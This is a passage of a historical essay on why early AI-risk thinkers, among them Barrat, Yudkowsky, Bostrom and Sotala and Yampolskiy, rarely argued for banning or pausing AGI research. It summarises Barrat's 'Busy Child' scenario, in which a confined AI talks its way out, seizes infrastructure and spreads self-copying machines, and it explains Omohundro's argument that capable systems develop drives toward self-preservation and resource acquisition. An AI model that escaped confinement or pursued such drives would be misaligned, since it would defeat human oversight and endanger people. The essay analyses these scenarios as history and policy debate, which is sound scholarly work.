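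The word "knowingly" also makes the moratorium hard to apply, because there is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine. A company whose engineers sincerely believe that no computer can be conscious could say it was not knowingly risking anything. If governments removed the word, the moratorium might cover almost all advanced AI, because nobody can rule out consciousness. Metzinger could answer that a review board should decide which risks are serious, but the board would have no test either.

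In 2025 the philosopher Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas shared Metzinger's concern but proposed a milder approach in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*. They would allow organisations to develop conscious AI only if doing so contributed significantly to understanding conscious AI and preventing its mistreatment, and if the developers took effective steps to limit suffering. They also recommended proceeding in stages and consulting outside experts. Organisations would adopt these principles voluntarily, which left the decision largely to the people doing the research.

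### Reviews that AI researchers have faced

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. The organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist question in 2021. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues analysed the 2020 statements and concluded that authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives to take the exercise seriously.

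The NeurIPS review takes place after the research is finished, so the conference can refuse to publish a dangerous result but cannot stop anyone from producing it. Researchers can also post the paper online themselves. Yampolskiy wanted his board to decide before the research began.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which also began in 2020, comes closer to his design. Researchers who apply for certain AI grants must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes, and the university releases the money only after the process is complete. Its founders created the review partly because the Common Rule keeps IRBs from considering the long-range effects of research on society.

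Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the Stanford review, reported on its first 41 proposals in 2021. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These answers are self-reported, and researchers whose funding depends on a panel may be reluctant to criticise it. Still, the results are evidence against the fear that scientists would treat any such review as a pointless obstacle.

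The Stanford panel mostly helped researchers improve projects that were going to proceed. Its members did not have to decide whether a proposal might lead to AGI, and nobody asked them to forbid a whole line of research. They had influence only over people who wanted the university's grants. By 2020 the largest AI systems came from companies that paid for their own research and could start projects without asking any such panel.

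## Barrat's Our Final Invention and the popular warnings of 2013

James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, wrote for people who had never heard of AGI, whereas Yampolskiy had made his case for review boards mainly to other researchers. In 2000, while working on a television film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Barrat interviewed Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. He recalled in *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, a Smithsonian magazine interview about his book, that Kurzweil and Brooks were optimistic about intelligent machines, but Clarke thought people would have to compete with them and would probably lose. Barrat began asking AI researchers what could go wrong, and his book came out on 1 October 2013.

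### The Busy Child

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* begins with a story about a program that its makers call the Busy Child. It rewrites its own code every few minutes and becomes 3% more intelligent each time. The makers have cut it off from every network. It passes human intelligence, and within two days it is a thousand times as intelligent as any person.

The story's arithmetic is roughly right. At 3% compound growth, a thousandfold increase takes 234 rewrites, which leaves about 12 minutes for each. But this requires every rewrite to bring the same percentage gain. If each gain were 1% smaller than the one before, so that 2.97% followed 3%, the machine would level off at about 20 times its starting intelligence, however long it ran. The story gives no reason for the gains to hold steady, and McDermott had challenged Good's argument on this point. A machine 20 times as intelligent as a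 person might still be very dangerous, though it is unclear what "20 times as intelligent" means.

Barrat based his account of the machine's motives on the work of Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued that a sufficiently intelligent system will develop drives for efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity in pursuit of almost any goal, even if nobody programs them in. Barrat extended the self-preservation argument in a passage that appears in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, writing that a machine that expects to run forever might remove threats that would not appear for a thousand years, and that those threats could include people.

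The Busy Child therefore wants to get out. Barrat asks readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. The prisoner could offer the mice a recipe for cheese torte, a longer life, or protection from a machine the cats are building. The Busy Child hates no one, but once free it takes over power and water supplies and has tiny self-copying machines turn the planet's matter into something it can use.

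Barrat got the speed of this last step wrong. His machines copy themselves every minute and a half and number 68 billion after ten hours, but at that rate they would reach 68 billion in less than an hour. Reaching that total in ten hours fits a copying time of about 1,000 seconds, which Drexler had used in *Engines of Creation*. In Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), the programmer John Walker noticed another error, a reference to "Newton's second law of thermodynamics", and thought such errors did not affect the argument. That seems right, since faster copying would only make the danger greater.

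Barrat acknowledged that Good, Vinge, Omohundro and others had laid the foundations. He said his new contribution was the argument that people would also misuse AI before it reached human level. He cited the US National Security Agency's mining of telephone and email records and the development of weapons that could kill without a human decision.

Brown and Duguid had told Joy that societies slow a technology down once it starts to hurt people. By that reasoning, if AI did serious damage years before it could escape control, the public might demand limits in time. But Barrat expected people to suffer the consequences of mistakes before they had a chance to learn about them.

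### Why the builders were not alarmed

Barrat also found that everyone he interviewed knew about the risk of runaway AI but nobody spent any time on it, according to Matt Miller's (2013) Washington Post column, *Artificial intelligence*. The book describes less awareness. In a passage quoted by John (2016), in *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"*, Barrat says that only a minority of the AGI developers he spoke to had read anything by MIRI, the Oxford institute or Omohundro, and that many did not know anyone was studying the danger.

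He had several explanations. Some experts thought human-level AI too remote to worry about. Others had contracts with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and avoided subjects they considered political. He also blamed normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that a disaster will not happen because it has not happened yet.

Peter McCluskey (2014), in a review also titled *Our Final Invention*, complained that Barrat was not curious enough about why experts disagreed. Barrat treated critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly. In McCluskey's experience, critics who ignored one step of the argument had often considered and rejected a different step, and saw no need to go on. The complaint is fair, because using normalcy bias to explain why critics are wrong doesn't show that they are wrong.

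The diagnosis also does not fit well with another remark Barrat made to Miller, that it was alarming how many highly placed people in AI had "bug out" houses to flee to if things went badly. People who buy a refuge are not assuming that everything will stay normal. If Barrat's impression was accurate, some of them were worried enough to protect their own families but did not ask for limits on the work. He gave no names or numbers, so it is impossible to tell how common this was.

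### What Barrat asked for

In the first chapter of *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, Barrat says he wrote the book to warn people that AI could drive humanity to extinction, and that this is likely unless they begin preparing "very, very carefully now". He then invites them to join a conversation, but he does not call for AI research to stop.

Barrat goes further in one sentence of that chapter, writing that people considering whether to develop technology that leads to superintelligence should first solve the problem of its disposition towards humans. Taken strictly, this implies a moratorium until the problem is solved, because nobody had solved it. But he does not say who should hold developers to this requirement or what should happen to projects already under way.

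In another passage, quoted in Quicksilber's *Our Final Invention* (2014), Barrat writes that human survival may depend on developing AGI with something like consciousness and human understanding, "even friendliness, built in". That would require people to understand intelligent machines well enough to avoid surprises.

Barrat was more specific in interviews. He told Smithsonian magazine that it was time for "an Asilomar Conference for A.I.", modelled on the biologists' meeting of 1975. He also wanted a partnership between governments and companies, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which AI developers would share ideas about security.

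Both comparisons suggest more than Barrat asked for. Katja Grace notes in a report on the conference that a moratorium was already in force when the biologists met. Barrat mentioned the moratorium with approval but called only for a similar conference. AI researchers had not halted any work, so they would have had no moratorium to lift and less pressure to agree on strict terms. The atomic agency sends inspectors to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but a body in which companies exchange advice would have no such power.

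Barrat wanted some kind of control over AI. He told Science Book a Day (2013) that his subject was the hazards of its "unrestricted development", and he told Smithsonian magazine that unregulated AI would be catastrophic. He hoped an informed public would push governments towards openness and safety partnerships. He gave much the same advice in Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), although by then he expected AGI by about 2030. If enough people understood the danger, he said, they would make businesses consider safety and vote for measures that promote "AI stewardship". He did not ask for a ban or a pause in any of these interviews.

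He had the familiar doubts about a halt. John reports his view that even if some people gave up AGI, others would continue developing it, including reckless states, criminal gangs and perhaps hackers in basements. The book also quotes Vinge's argument against laws requiring a halt.

Yet Barrat's argument supports a halt better than it supports his recommendations. He thought it "wishful" to expect a machine to keep safe goals through many rounds of rewriting itself. He had little trust in confinement, as the Busy Child shows. He rejected Kurzweil's hope that people would merge with the machines, because people are not reliably safe either and greater intelligence might make them more aggressive. He also expected AGI to make heavy use of neural networks, which in his view can never be "truly and verifiably" safe because nobody understands what happens inside them. These beliefs gave him little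 reason to think that a conference of AI developers would find a safe way to proceed.

The most technical remedy Barrat mentioned was Omohundro's "scaffolding", in which a provably safe AI helps to build a more capable one, proves that it is safe too, and so on. Scaffolding faces the difficulty with such proofs that Yampolskiy and Fox had described, and it also takes time. Anyone who skipped the proofs could overtake the people doing them, so the plan probably needs some restriction on everyone else. Barrat understood the race but proposed nothing strong enough to stop it. He acknowledged that even a modest partnership faced obstacles, because Google and IBM would not want to share their secrets and the Pentagon would not open its laboratories to China.

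### What the reviewers disputed

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wrote about the book in *The New Yorker* that October, doubted that the drives were inherent in every complex system with a goal, because existing AI showed no tendency to protect itself or gather resources. He conceded that machines' goals could change as they became smarter, and thought Barrat was right to raise the subject. Omohundro could reply that the drives come from planning. A program that cannot foresee being switched off has no reason to prevent it, so the behaviour of 2013 programs was weak evidence either way.

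Quicksilber's reviewer found the danger more convincing than the timetable. Barrat had argued that the brain was probably about as complex as the weather systems and nuclear explosions that supercomputers already modelled. The reviewer answered that a model of the weather is not weather, and that a detailed model of a brain might not think. This objection works better against machine consciousness than against machine intelligence, because a simulated calculation still gives a real answer, and a machine needs only real answers to outwit people.

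The same review raises a problem for Barrat's suggestion to build human understanding into AI. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, argued that AI will not turn against its makers because it lacks human desires for power and status. If he was right, making machines more like people could make them more dangerous. Omohundro's argument counts against Hawkins because it does not depend on the machine wanting power for its own sake.

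McCluskey thought the book's weakest claim was that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours. Many people who had worked on AGI dismissed this as too improbable to deserve much attention, and Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. McCluskey wanted Barrat to discuss an AGI that took years to surpass people. He also asked whether someone who saw only a 1% chance that the first AGI would take over the world should worry about it.

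*The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Allison Berke's essay for a US Air Force journal, summarises Barrat's answer to the second question: a threat to human existence is more urgent than a likely but moderate harm, as long as its probability is above zero. As a general rule, this would make too many threats urgent, because people can imagine any number of disasters with a tiny probability. The argument is persuasive at 1%, since that chance of killing seven billion people amounts to 70 million expected deaths. The speed of the takeover matters more for policy. If it takes years, officials might still have time to restrict a dangerous machine after seeing what it can do, but if it takes two days, any limits have to be in force beforehand.

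Other reviewers argued about the book's tone. John called it "a rhetorical tract" by someone who had made up his mind before he started, and quoted several ominous asides as evidence. He also noted that Barrat had treated a superintelligence as if it had human emotions, an error that Barrat warns his readers about and that Yudkowsky pointed out to him in an interview.

Ronald Bailey had attacked McKibben for wanting to stop new technologies, but in *Is Skynet inevitable?* he called Barrat's book "terrific" and thought it made a strong case that AGI would arrive within a couple of decades. He compared Barrat's fears to Skynet, the murderous defence network in the *Terminator* films. The comparison is misleading, because Barrat writes that it is a fallacy to expect a superintelligence to dislike people.

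### What they said about stopping

Few reviewers asked whether anyone should prevent the machines from being built. Seth Baum, who directed a research group on global catastrophes, did ask in his Scientific American review of *Our Final Invention*. He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. He was less sure than Barrat that AI would transform the world, but he thought it much more likely than a major asteroid impact.

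Baum's main criticism was that the book was weak on solutions, with only about half a chapter, by his count, on what anyone could do. The two options he saw were to design safe AI and to avoid designing dangerous AI. He did not think safety research was enough, because dangerous AI is easier to build and so likely to come first. He wrote that "measures to prevent people from building dangerous AI should be pursued", and suggested that a ban on high-frequency trading "might not be a bad place to start".

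Baum did not explain how that would help. A trading program is narrow AI, and forbidding it would not delay AGI by much. A ban might still have been useful practice, because regulators could define the activity by its speed and exchanges already kept records of every trade. It would also have shown that a government could forbid a profitable use of AI. AGI research is harder to define. Baum was also hopeful because "it's in no one's interest for humanity to get destroyed". That is true, but each developer can share that interest and still believe that its own machine will be the safe one.

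Two others came close to discussing restrictions. Miller asked President Obama to appoint a commission on the promise and dangers of AI, which might have considered restrictions but would not have imposed any. Berke thought that Barrat, Kurzweil and Bostrom had all neglected earlier technologies whose predicted catastrophes did not happen. Her examples were nuclear weapons and space travel, and she credited the outcomes partly to deliberate cooperation between countries and partly to technical limits and safeguards.

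Neither McCluskey nor Quicksilber's reviewer discussed restricting AGI research. Walker described the race to build AGI first and predicted that fear of rivals would keep it going.

The risk community welcomed the book. On the publisher's page for *Our Final Invention*, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, calls it the best book yet on "the most important problem of the twenty-first century". Hibbard, who had spent years asking for regulation, praised it for explaining the danger of design mistakes to general readers. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, called it "a *Silent Spring* for the twenty-first century". None of these endorsements mentions limits on research. Vassar may not have intended the parallel, but Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides did not ask for a complete ban either, and it helped start the movement that won one on most American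 uses of DDT ten years later.

### Other popular warnings

Barrat was one of several authors who warned general readers about the danger in these years. The economist James Miller, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cited on desperate owners and competing developers, published *Singularity Rising* in 2012. He described military competition over AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by building the machine whatever its rival does, so both build it, even if both would prefer that neither did. The usual way out is an agreement that each side can verify. But Miller focused much of the book on how individuals should prepare, and its subtitle refers to "surviving and thriving" in a more dangerous world.

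Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Smarter Than Us* (2014), a short book that MIRI published. He focused on how hard it is to state human values precisely enough for a machine, and he wanted more people to work on that problem or fund it. His advice amounted to differential progress, explained in plain language. Barrat put more faith in public pressure than Armstrong did.

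The sceptical article *Questioning the Hype About Artificial Intelligence* groups Barrat and Bostrom with Louis Del Monte, a former IBM researcher whose *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* also appeared in 2013. Del Monte came closer to asking for a legal limit when he pointed out in a 2014 *Business Insider* interview that no legislation restricted how intelligent or interconnected a machine could be.

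*Superintelligence*, by Bostrom, was published in Britain in July 2014 and soon became the best known of these books. It ranked 17th on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books that August. Musk recommended it on Twitter the same month and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates endorsed it in 2015, and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had read on the subject. Barrat's book was less prominent but had still done well. It received notices in the *Washington Post* and *The New Yorker*, and the *Huffington Post* listed it among the definitive technology books of 2013. Barrat published a second book on the subject in 2025.

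The success of *Superintelligence* did little at first to promote restrictions on AGI research. Bostrom doubted that people could hold back an important technology permanently, and he wrote mostly about how to control the machine. Reason's *Ronald Bailey Wonders If Artificial Intelligence Will Destroy Humanity* introduced a review of the book by recalling the novel *Dune*, in which anyone who builds a thinking machine faces death, and asked whether humanity should permit such machines. Bailey answered that the essential task was to make sure people survived them. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in December 2015. Readers who are convinced that somebody will build a superintelligence may decide to build it themselves, because they want the builder to be careful and most people consider themselves careful.

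## Why the risk community did not take up restriction, 2000–2014

In November 2012, LessWrong readers had a week to comment on a draft of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which then had Luke Muehlhauser as a third author. Sotala announced the draft in *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, writing that the paper commented on each proposal from "an SI-ish point of view" (SI was the Singularity Institute). The journal version, which appeared online in December 2014, is the closest thing to a considered statement of why the community did not ask for a ban.

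### The survey's two verdicts

Sotala and Yampolskiy were "generally supportive of regulation", but did not know which kind would work best. Governments had brought many technologies under international rules, and an arms race over AGI seemed to them one of the worst things that could happen. They did not consider relinquishment "a viable class of proposals". There was no precedent for permanently giving up such a general technology, and they saw no theoretical reason to think that relinquishment would work.

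Yampolskiy signed this two years after proposing boards that could forbid AGI research. The two positions were consistent, because he and Sotala classed his boards as regulation, along with Wilson's treaty and its temporary prohibitions, and what they rejected was abandoning AGI altogether. A general halt of 20 or 30 years falls somewhere between regulation and abandonment. They mentioned a paper in which Weng and colleagues considered a ban lasting until people could settle conflicts between human and robot values, but they did not assess temporary bans separately. The lack of a precedent for permanently giving up a technology is not an argument against a temporary halt.

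The lack of precedent is not a very strong objection to a permanent ban either. Few technologies have been as general as electricity or the computer, and no government seriously tried to give those up, because nobody thought they might end humanity. With almost no attempts on record, there is little evidence about whether one would fail. Researchers have since looked at narrower cases, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social attitudes strongly influence whether anyone pursues a technology. A drug company that had defied medical ethics and infected volunteers with covid to test a vaccine would have risked its standing in the profession, and perhaps its existence, as well as a fine. Such cases are not precedents for giving up a general technology, but they suggest that a ban would not have to rely on law enforcement alone.

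Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation but were not very hopeful about it. They thought a single country's refusal might lead to catastrophe, and that limits in one country might encourage others to hurry. They also thought regulators would need the support of AGI developers, because developers who found the rules annoying and the fears overblown would obey only the letter of the law. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt had suggested that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious to everyone. But full AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty, so anyone who expected this had a reason to prepare one in advance.

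### Yudkowsky's objection to unanimous strategies

Much of the reasoning behind these verdicts was more than ten years old. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length paper for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky (2001) compared AI with cloning and genetically modified food. He thought opponents of cloning succeed if it stays rare, while opponents of AI succeed only if nobody ever builds it. He also complained that Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, as if humanity could make decisions like a single person, and argued that world hunger would be much easier to end if it could.

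Yudkowsky accepted that the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. But he argued that computers would still get cheaper, until a country outside the agreement could build an AI, then a faction, and finally a lone hacker in a basement. He wanted to see a test case before he would believe that anyone could halt the progress of computers, and suggested that the world first give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

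Yudkowsky (2008) developed this into a general scheme in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A small group with enough talent and money can carry out a local strategy. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a group, such as voters or AI researchers, to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person defects. He wrote that halting a technology tends to require "an impossible unanimous strategy", and he compared such a strategy to dealing cards from a pack and hoping that the ace of clubs never turns up.

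He preferred the local strategy of building a friendly AI first. He expected sharp jumps in machine intelligence, so the first machine to cross some threshold might determine what happened to everyone else. One team would then need to succeed only once. The technical work would be extremely difficult, but he thought raising a hundred million dollars would be vastly easier than pushing through a change in world politics.

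The difference between succeeding once and succeeding forever is important, but a ban on AGI would not necessarily have to last forever. Hibbard had pointed this out to Yudkowsky in 2003, writing that enforcement would be necessary only until safe superintelligent machines existed, since the problem would then be theirs. A ban that lasted until one team finished its work would help that team. Yudkowsky also did not regard slowing a technology as impossible. He classed it as majoritarian, meaning that it was difficult but could sometimes work for people with decades to spend on it. He advised anyone unwilling to give their whole life to such a strategy not to bother.

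In a 2001 message to the Extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky also argued that trying to slow AI would increase the risk, partly because rogue factions would continue in secret. He accused Joy of treating a 60% existential risk and a 20% one as identical disasters. A rough calculation, not his own, uses these figures to estimate when a ban would help. If open development carries a 20% risk and secret development a 60% risk, and a ban either works completely or leaves the field to the rogues, then it reduces the risk only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of working. But this threshold depends heavily on how safe the open projects are. If they had a 95% chance of killing everyone and the secret ones a 99% chance, a ban with only a 5% chance of working would be worth trying.

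In 2001 Yudkowsky was fairly optimistic about careful builders. He predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as much programming effort on friendliness as on everything else. If so, safety would not slow a project down much, and its builders would have little need for a law to hold back their rivals. He made an exception for the case where computing power became so abundant that people could evolve AI by trial and error. Careless projects would then have an advantage, and he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. That is an argument for limiting the number of projects, though he did not use it as one.

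Yudkowsky also opposed delay because faster computers would make AI easier to build without making it easier to build a friendly one, so every year of waiting would put AI within reach of less capable people. He concluded that the best time to build a friendly AI was soon after AI became feasible. This is a good argument against stopping AI research while chips keep improving, but it also supports limits on chips, if anyone could enforce them. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky counted faster computers as a net harm and joked that every eighteen months "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point".

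By 2013 Yudkowsky thought safety would take far more work. That October he and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's plans with Holden Karnofsky, who advised philanthropists, and two younger researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said one kind of self-modifying design might produce something useful after another 50 years of research, but would still scare him. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI, which would be hard to make safe afterwards. Yudkowsky had never had much hope that a typical AGI project would use MIRI's results if MIRI simply handed them over.

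Careless builders would therefore have the faster method and would probably not listen to advice. All of this made slowing them down more valuable. But when Yudkowsky explained MIRI's mission, he said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". Karnofsky then listed what he saw as the key questions, none of which was about slowing anyone else's work: whether MIRI should build its own friendly AI or publish research for others, whether its technical problems were useful, and whether it was attracting the right people.

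### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom (2002) reached a similar conclusion about bans in *Existential Risks* but stated the conditions more carefully. He wrote that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, "it is probably impossible to prevent it from being developed". He limited this claim to a world with many independent powers and little surveillance, and said it applied especially to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few cheats do little harm, but not for a self-copying machine that could destroy the biosphere after a single release.

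By these conditions, whether anyone could stop AGI depended on how much hardware it needed. A ban would be hopeless if a desktop computer was enough, but if AGI took vast numbers of advanced chips, it would depend on the kind of large factory that Branwen described ten years later.

Bostrom was willing to support a more drastic policy to restrict nanotechnology than anything Joy or Hibbard asked for. He imagined that a laboratory had built the first assembler and that dangerous self-copying machines were much easier to make than defences against them. He argued that countries should then agree to limit the use of assemblers temporarily and monitor one another. If a country refused to join and could not be persuaded, the others should use force before it attacked anyone. He thought that going ahead without adequate regulation would itself be an act of aggression.

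He did not recommend the same for AI, because he wanted superintelligence to arrive early. He thought people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that it could help with other threats, for example by advising on policy and speeding up defences against nanotechnology. Nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. The argument is sound if most of the danger to humanity comes from other threats and waiting does not make superintelligence safer. Someone who thinks AI is the greatest danger, and that safety research needs time, should draw the opposite conclusion.

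Bostrom's idea of existential risk also counted against a permanent ban. One of his examples was a misguided world government that stops technological progress. A permanent global ban on AGI could therefore be the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. A temporary ban would avoid this problem unless it proved hard to end.

Bostrom kept most of this reasoning in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. He argued that unless technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is physically possible. He compared humanity to children playing with a bomb. One child could put it down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and he thought it almost certain that one would press it. But he also wrote that slower progress in computer hardware would probably be better in the long term, because it would leave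 more time to learn how to control superintelligent machines.

### Members who wanted AI to come later

Bostrom's strategy of differential technological development had always been both to speed up safety and to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies". *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series that Muehlhauser began on LessWrong in 2012, lists differential technological development as a possible strategy, alongside confinement and a team to build friendly AI. In practice, the risk community worked almost entirely on speeding up safety.

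One difficulty was that nobody could be sure whether it was safer to slow AGI research or speed it up. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that it might be better to hold back AGI until philosophers had worked out what a safe one would value, but that it might also be better to invest in it immediately, while computers were still primitive enough for progress to be slow and gradual. In June 2013 Yudkowsky suggested on LessWrong that slower economic growth would improve humanity's chances. He thought that many people working in parallel could build an unsafe AI, while safety depended more on a few people thinking for a long time. He did not propose a policy to slow growth.

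Carl Shulman, who was associated with the Singularity Institute, did the most work on how governments might agree to limits. In a 2009 conference paper on arms control, he considered the danger that whoever was most willing to sacrifice safety for speed would win an AGI race. He thought AGI might be so destabilising that leaders would cooperate more than usual. Because governments are reluctant to admit inspectors to secret laboratories, he suggested that a machine could examine everything inside and report only whether it had found a violation.

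Goertzel, who had once directed research at the institute, proposed an "AI Nanny" in 2012. This machine would be somewhat more intelligent than people and have worldwide surveillance powers, and its purpose would be to delay more advanced AI until humanity understood it better. Karnofsky had similarly suggested that the first team to build a very capable question-answering system might use it to prevent anyone else from creating an AGI.

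These proposals show that much of the community accepted restriction in principle. Yudkowsky's plan also relied on it, since his friendly AI would have to stop later unfriendly ones. Proponents expected a machine to enforce the restriction because they did not trust governments to do it. But somebody would first have to build a powerful machine and make it safe, with no protection from less careful rivals in the meantime.

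### Whether they had tested the enforcement problem

In every major statement from this period, the community gave the difficulty of enforcement as a reason not to pursue restriction. This was sensible, because governments had not managed to eliminate nuclear weapons, and in 2005 or 2010 nobody knew whether AGI would need a data centre or only a laptop.

However, the community did little to find out how hard enforcement would be. When Hibbard drafted his rule in answer to Yudkowsky's challenge, he admitted that he had no practical experience of politics, security or law enforcement, and that professionals would have to refine his ideas. The institute could have looked for such professionals. Its paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) lists four kinds of research worth starting. It mentions international cooperation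 to avoid an arms race only as one item in a list of ways to improve institutions.

Yudkowsky also objected to regulation because a law could reward only the appearance of safety. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is code divided into clear, separate parts. People who did not understand the idea would write code that looked modular but wasn't. He thought a review board would be useful only if it was more competent than at least one of the leading projects, and that it might do damage by forcing its mistakes on the rest. This is a good objection to a law like Hibbard's about machines' goals, but it is much weaker against a limit on computing power, since an inspector can count chips without understanding friendliness.

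The community also judged politics and engineering by different standards. Nobody knew how to build a friendly AI, and Yudkowsky called the problem extremely difficult, yet he and his colleagues spent their careers on it. They seldom gave a treaty the same benefit of the doubt. They were mostly programmers, mathematicians and philosophers, and people tend to be more hopeful about the kinds of problems they are good at.

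### What they hoped AGI would bring

In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues answer Joy in a few sentences. They acknowledge that concern about AI had led him to suggest global restriction, but reply first that well-designed AI could offer "similarly enormous benefits", such as eradicating diseases and reducing the risk of nuclear war. They then add that these benefits, together with the competitive advantages, would make a treaty hard to enforce.

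These hopes were strongest at the beginning. The institute had first set out to build a self-improving AI itself, so it was unlikely to campaign for a law against building one. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected to be the lead researcher when the coding began. Some members also hoped to live long enough to benefit. Bostrom noted in 2002 that if what matters is getting people now alive into a better future, a safe transition that came 80 years later would still be a disaster for nearly all of them. He did not say whether he accepted that view.

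Many in the community shared another view, that the size of the benefits is a reason for patience. In a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that if future people count as much as present ones, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a short delay loses very little compared with extinction. Anyone who took this seriously should have accepted a pause of several decades for even a small gain in safety. Hope for AGI therefore explains why members opposed giving it up permanently, but it explains their lack of interest in a pause only if they cared especially about people already alive or thought that a pause would not make anyone safer.

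### How far away it seemed

In the 2013 conversation Yudkowsky spoke of an AGI project "30 years from now", and the survey begins with forecasts of 20 to 100 years. With so much time, working on theory first was natural. There was also little to restrict, since only a few small groups said they were trying to build AGI, and a politician who proposed a law against them would have looked ridiculous.

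But the community did not treat AGI's remoteness as a reason to delay safety research, which its members told sceptics had to start decades in advance. By Yudkowsky's own account, a political movement also takes decades, so it too had to start early. A ban would have been easiest in those years, before any large company or army depended on the research. AGI's remoteness better explains why nobody outside the community would have listened to a call for restriction than why its members did not make one.

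### Keeping AI researchers on their side

The institute wanted AI researchers to take up its ideas. In 2001 it planned to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" to help other projects, including commercial ones, make their systems friendly. This person would stay out of the institute's own development work to be free to sign other companies' secrecy agreements. Someone with that job could hardly have campaigned to close those companies down. Yudkowsky also feared that if the public turned against AI, friendly AI would be "tarred with the same brush".

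The field was not receptive in any case. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2008 chapter that AI researchers had made so many failed promises that discussing human-level machines had become taboo among them, and that they took anyone working on friendliness to be claiming to have a design powerful enough to need it. In 2013 Muehlhauser said he concentrated on technical research partly because academics responded to it much better than to work on strategy. They would presumably have responded even less well to a call for restrictions.

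This probably influenced members, but it is hard to say how much. They seldom gave it as their reason for rejecting a ban, although people discussed it more later, for example in Katja Grace's 2022 essay on slowing AI. It is also a poor explanation of Yudkowsky's position by 2013, when he had little hope of influencing typical AGI projects and so little goodwill to lose.

### The founding of DeepMind

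Some members had friends who were building AGI. Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* in 2021 that Yudkowsky had introduced Legg and Hassabis to Peter Thiel, and that Thiel's firm then invested in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn also invested, so two of the community's main donors had a financial stake in an AGI company. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

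In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Sotala and Yampolskiy cite his proposal for an organisation that would fund safe AGI as a venture capitalist does, backing promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. People who thought a ban impossible would have preferred the field to be led by someone like Legg rather than by someone who had never considered the risk.

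These ties cannot explain how the community's position began, because Yudkowsky published his case against relinquishment in 2001, before either donor supported the institute and nine years before DeepMind existed. They may have helped the position last, since it is awkward to call for a law against a friend's company, especially if one's main donors own part of it. But there is no good evidence that Thiel or Tallinn discouraged anyone from proposing limits, and people who already opposed a ban would have written the same things without pressure.

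The connections became much closer after 2014, which can make the earlier ones look more important than they were. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive, but at the time of the 2013 conversation he was a visitor who questioned MIRI's approach and doubted whether ordinary machine learning was as dangerous as Yudkowsky thought.

### What the advocates lacked

The people who wanted restriction did not make it easy to join them. De Garis wanted artilects built, Berglas came to believe that nothing could prevent AGI, and Joy and McKibben had other work. LessWrong readers who favoured safety research could donate to the Singularity Institute or apply to work there, but no organisation existed to limit AGI research.

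The advocates also had no common programme. Hibbard wanted a large government project to build a superintelligent machine, while McKibben wanted nobody to build one. Berglas's proposed limit on computers would have made Hibbard's project impossible. They could all have supported a moratorium on private AGI projects, but there is no sign that they discussed it. Apart from Hibbard, few of them explained how a government would find and stop an illegal project, so the usual objection about enforcement went mostly unanswered.

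Bostrom, at least, knew of the advocates, so ignorance of them does not explain his position. In 2002 he thanked Gubrud for comments on *Existential Risks* and Joy for discussions about it. A lack of organisation does not fully explain the community's choice either, because Friendly AI also had no organisation until its supporters founded one. If even a few members had thought restriction was the best hope, they could have started a group to advocate it.

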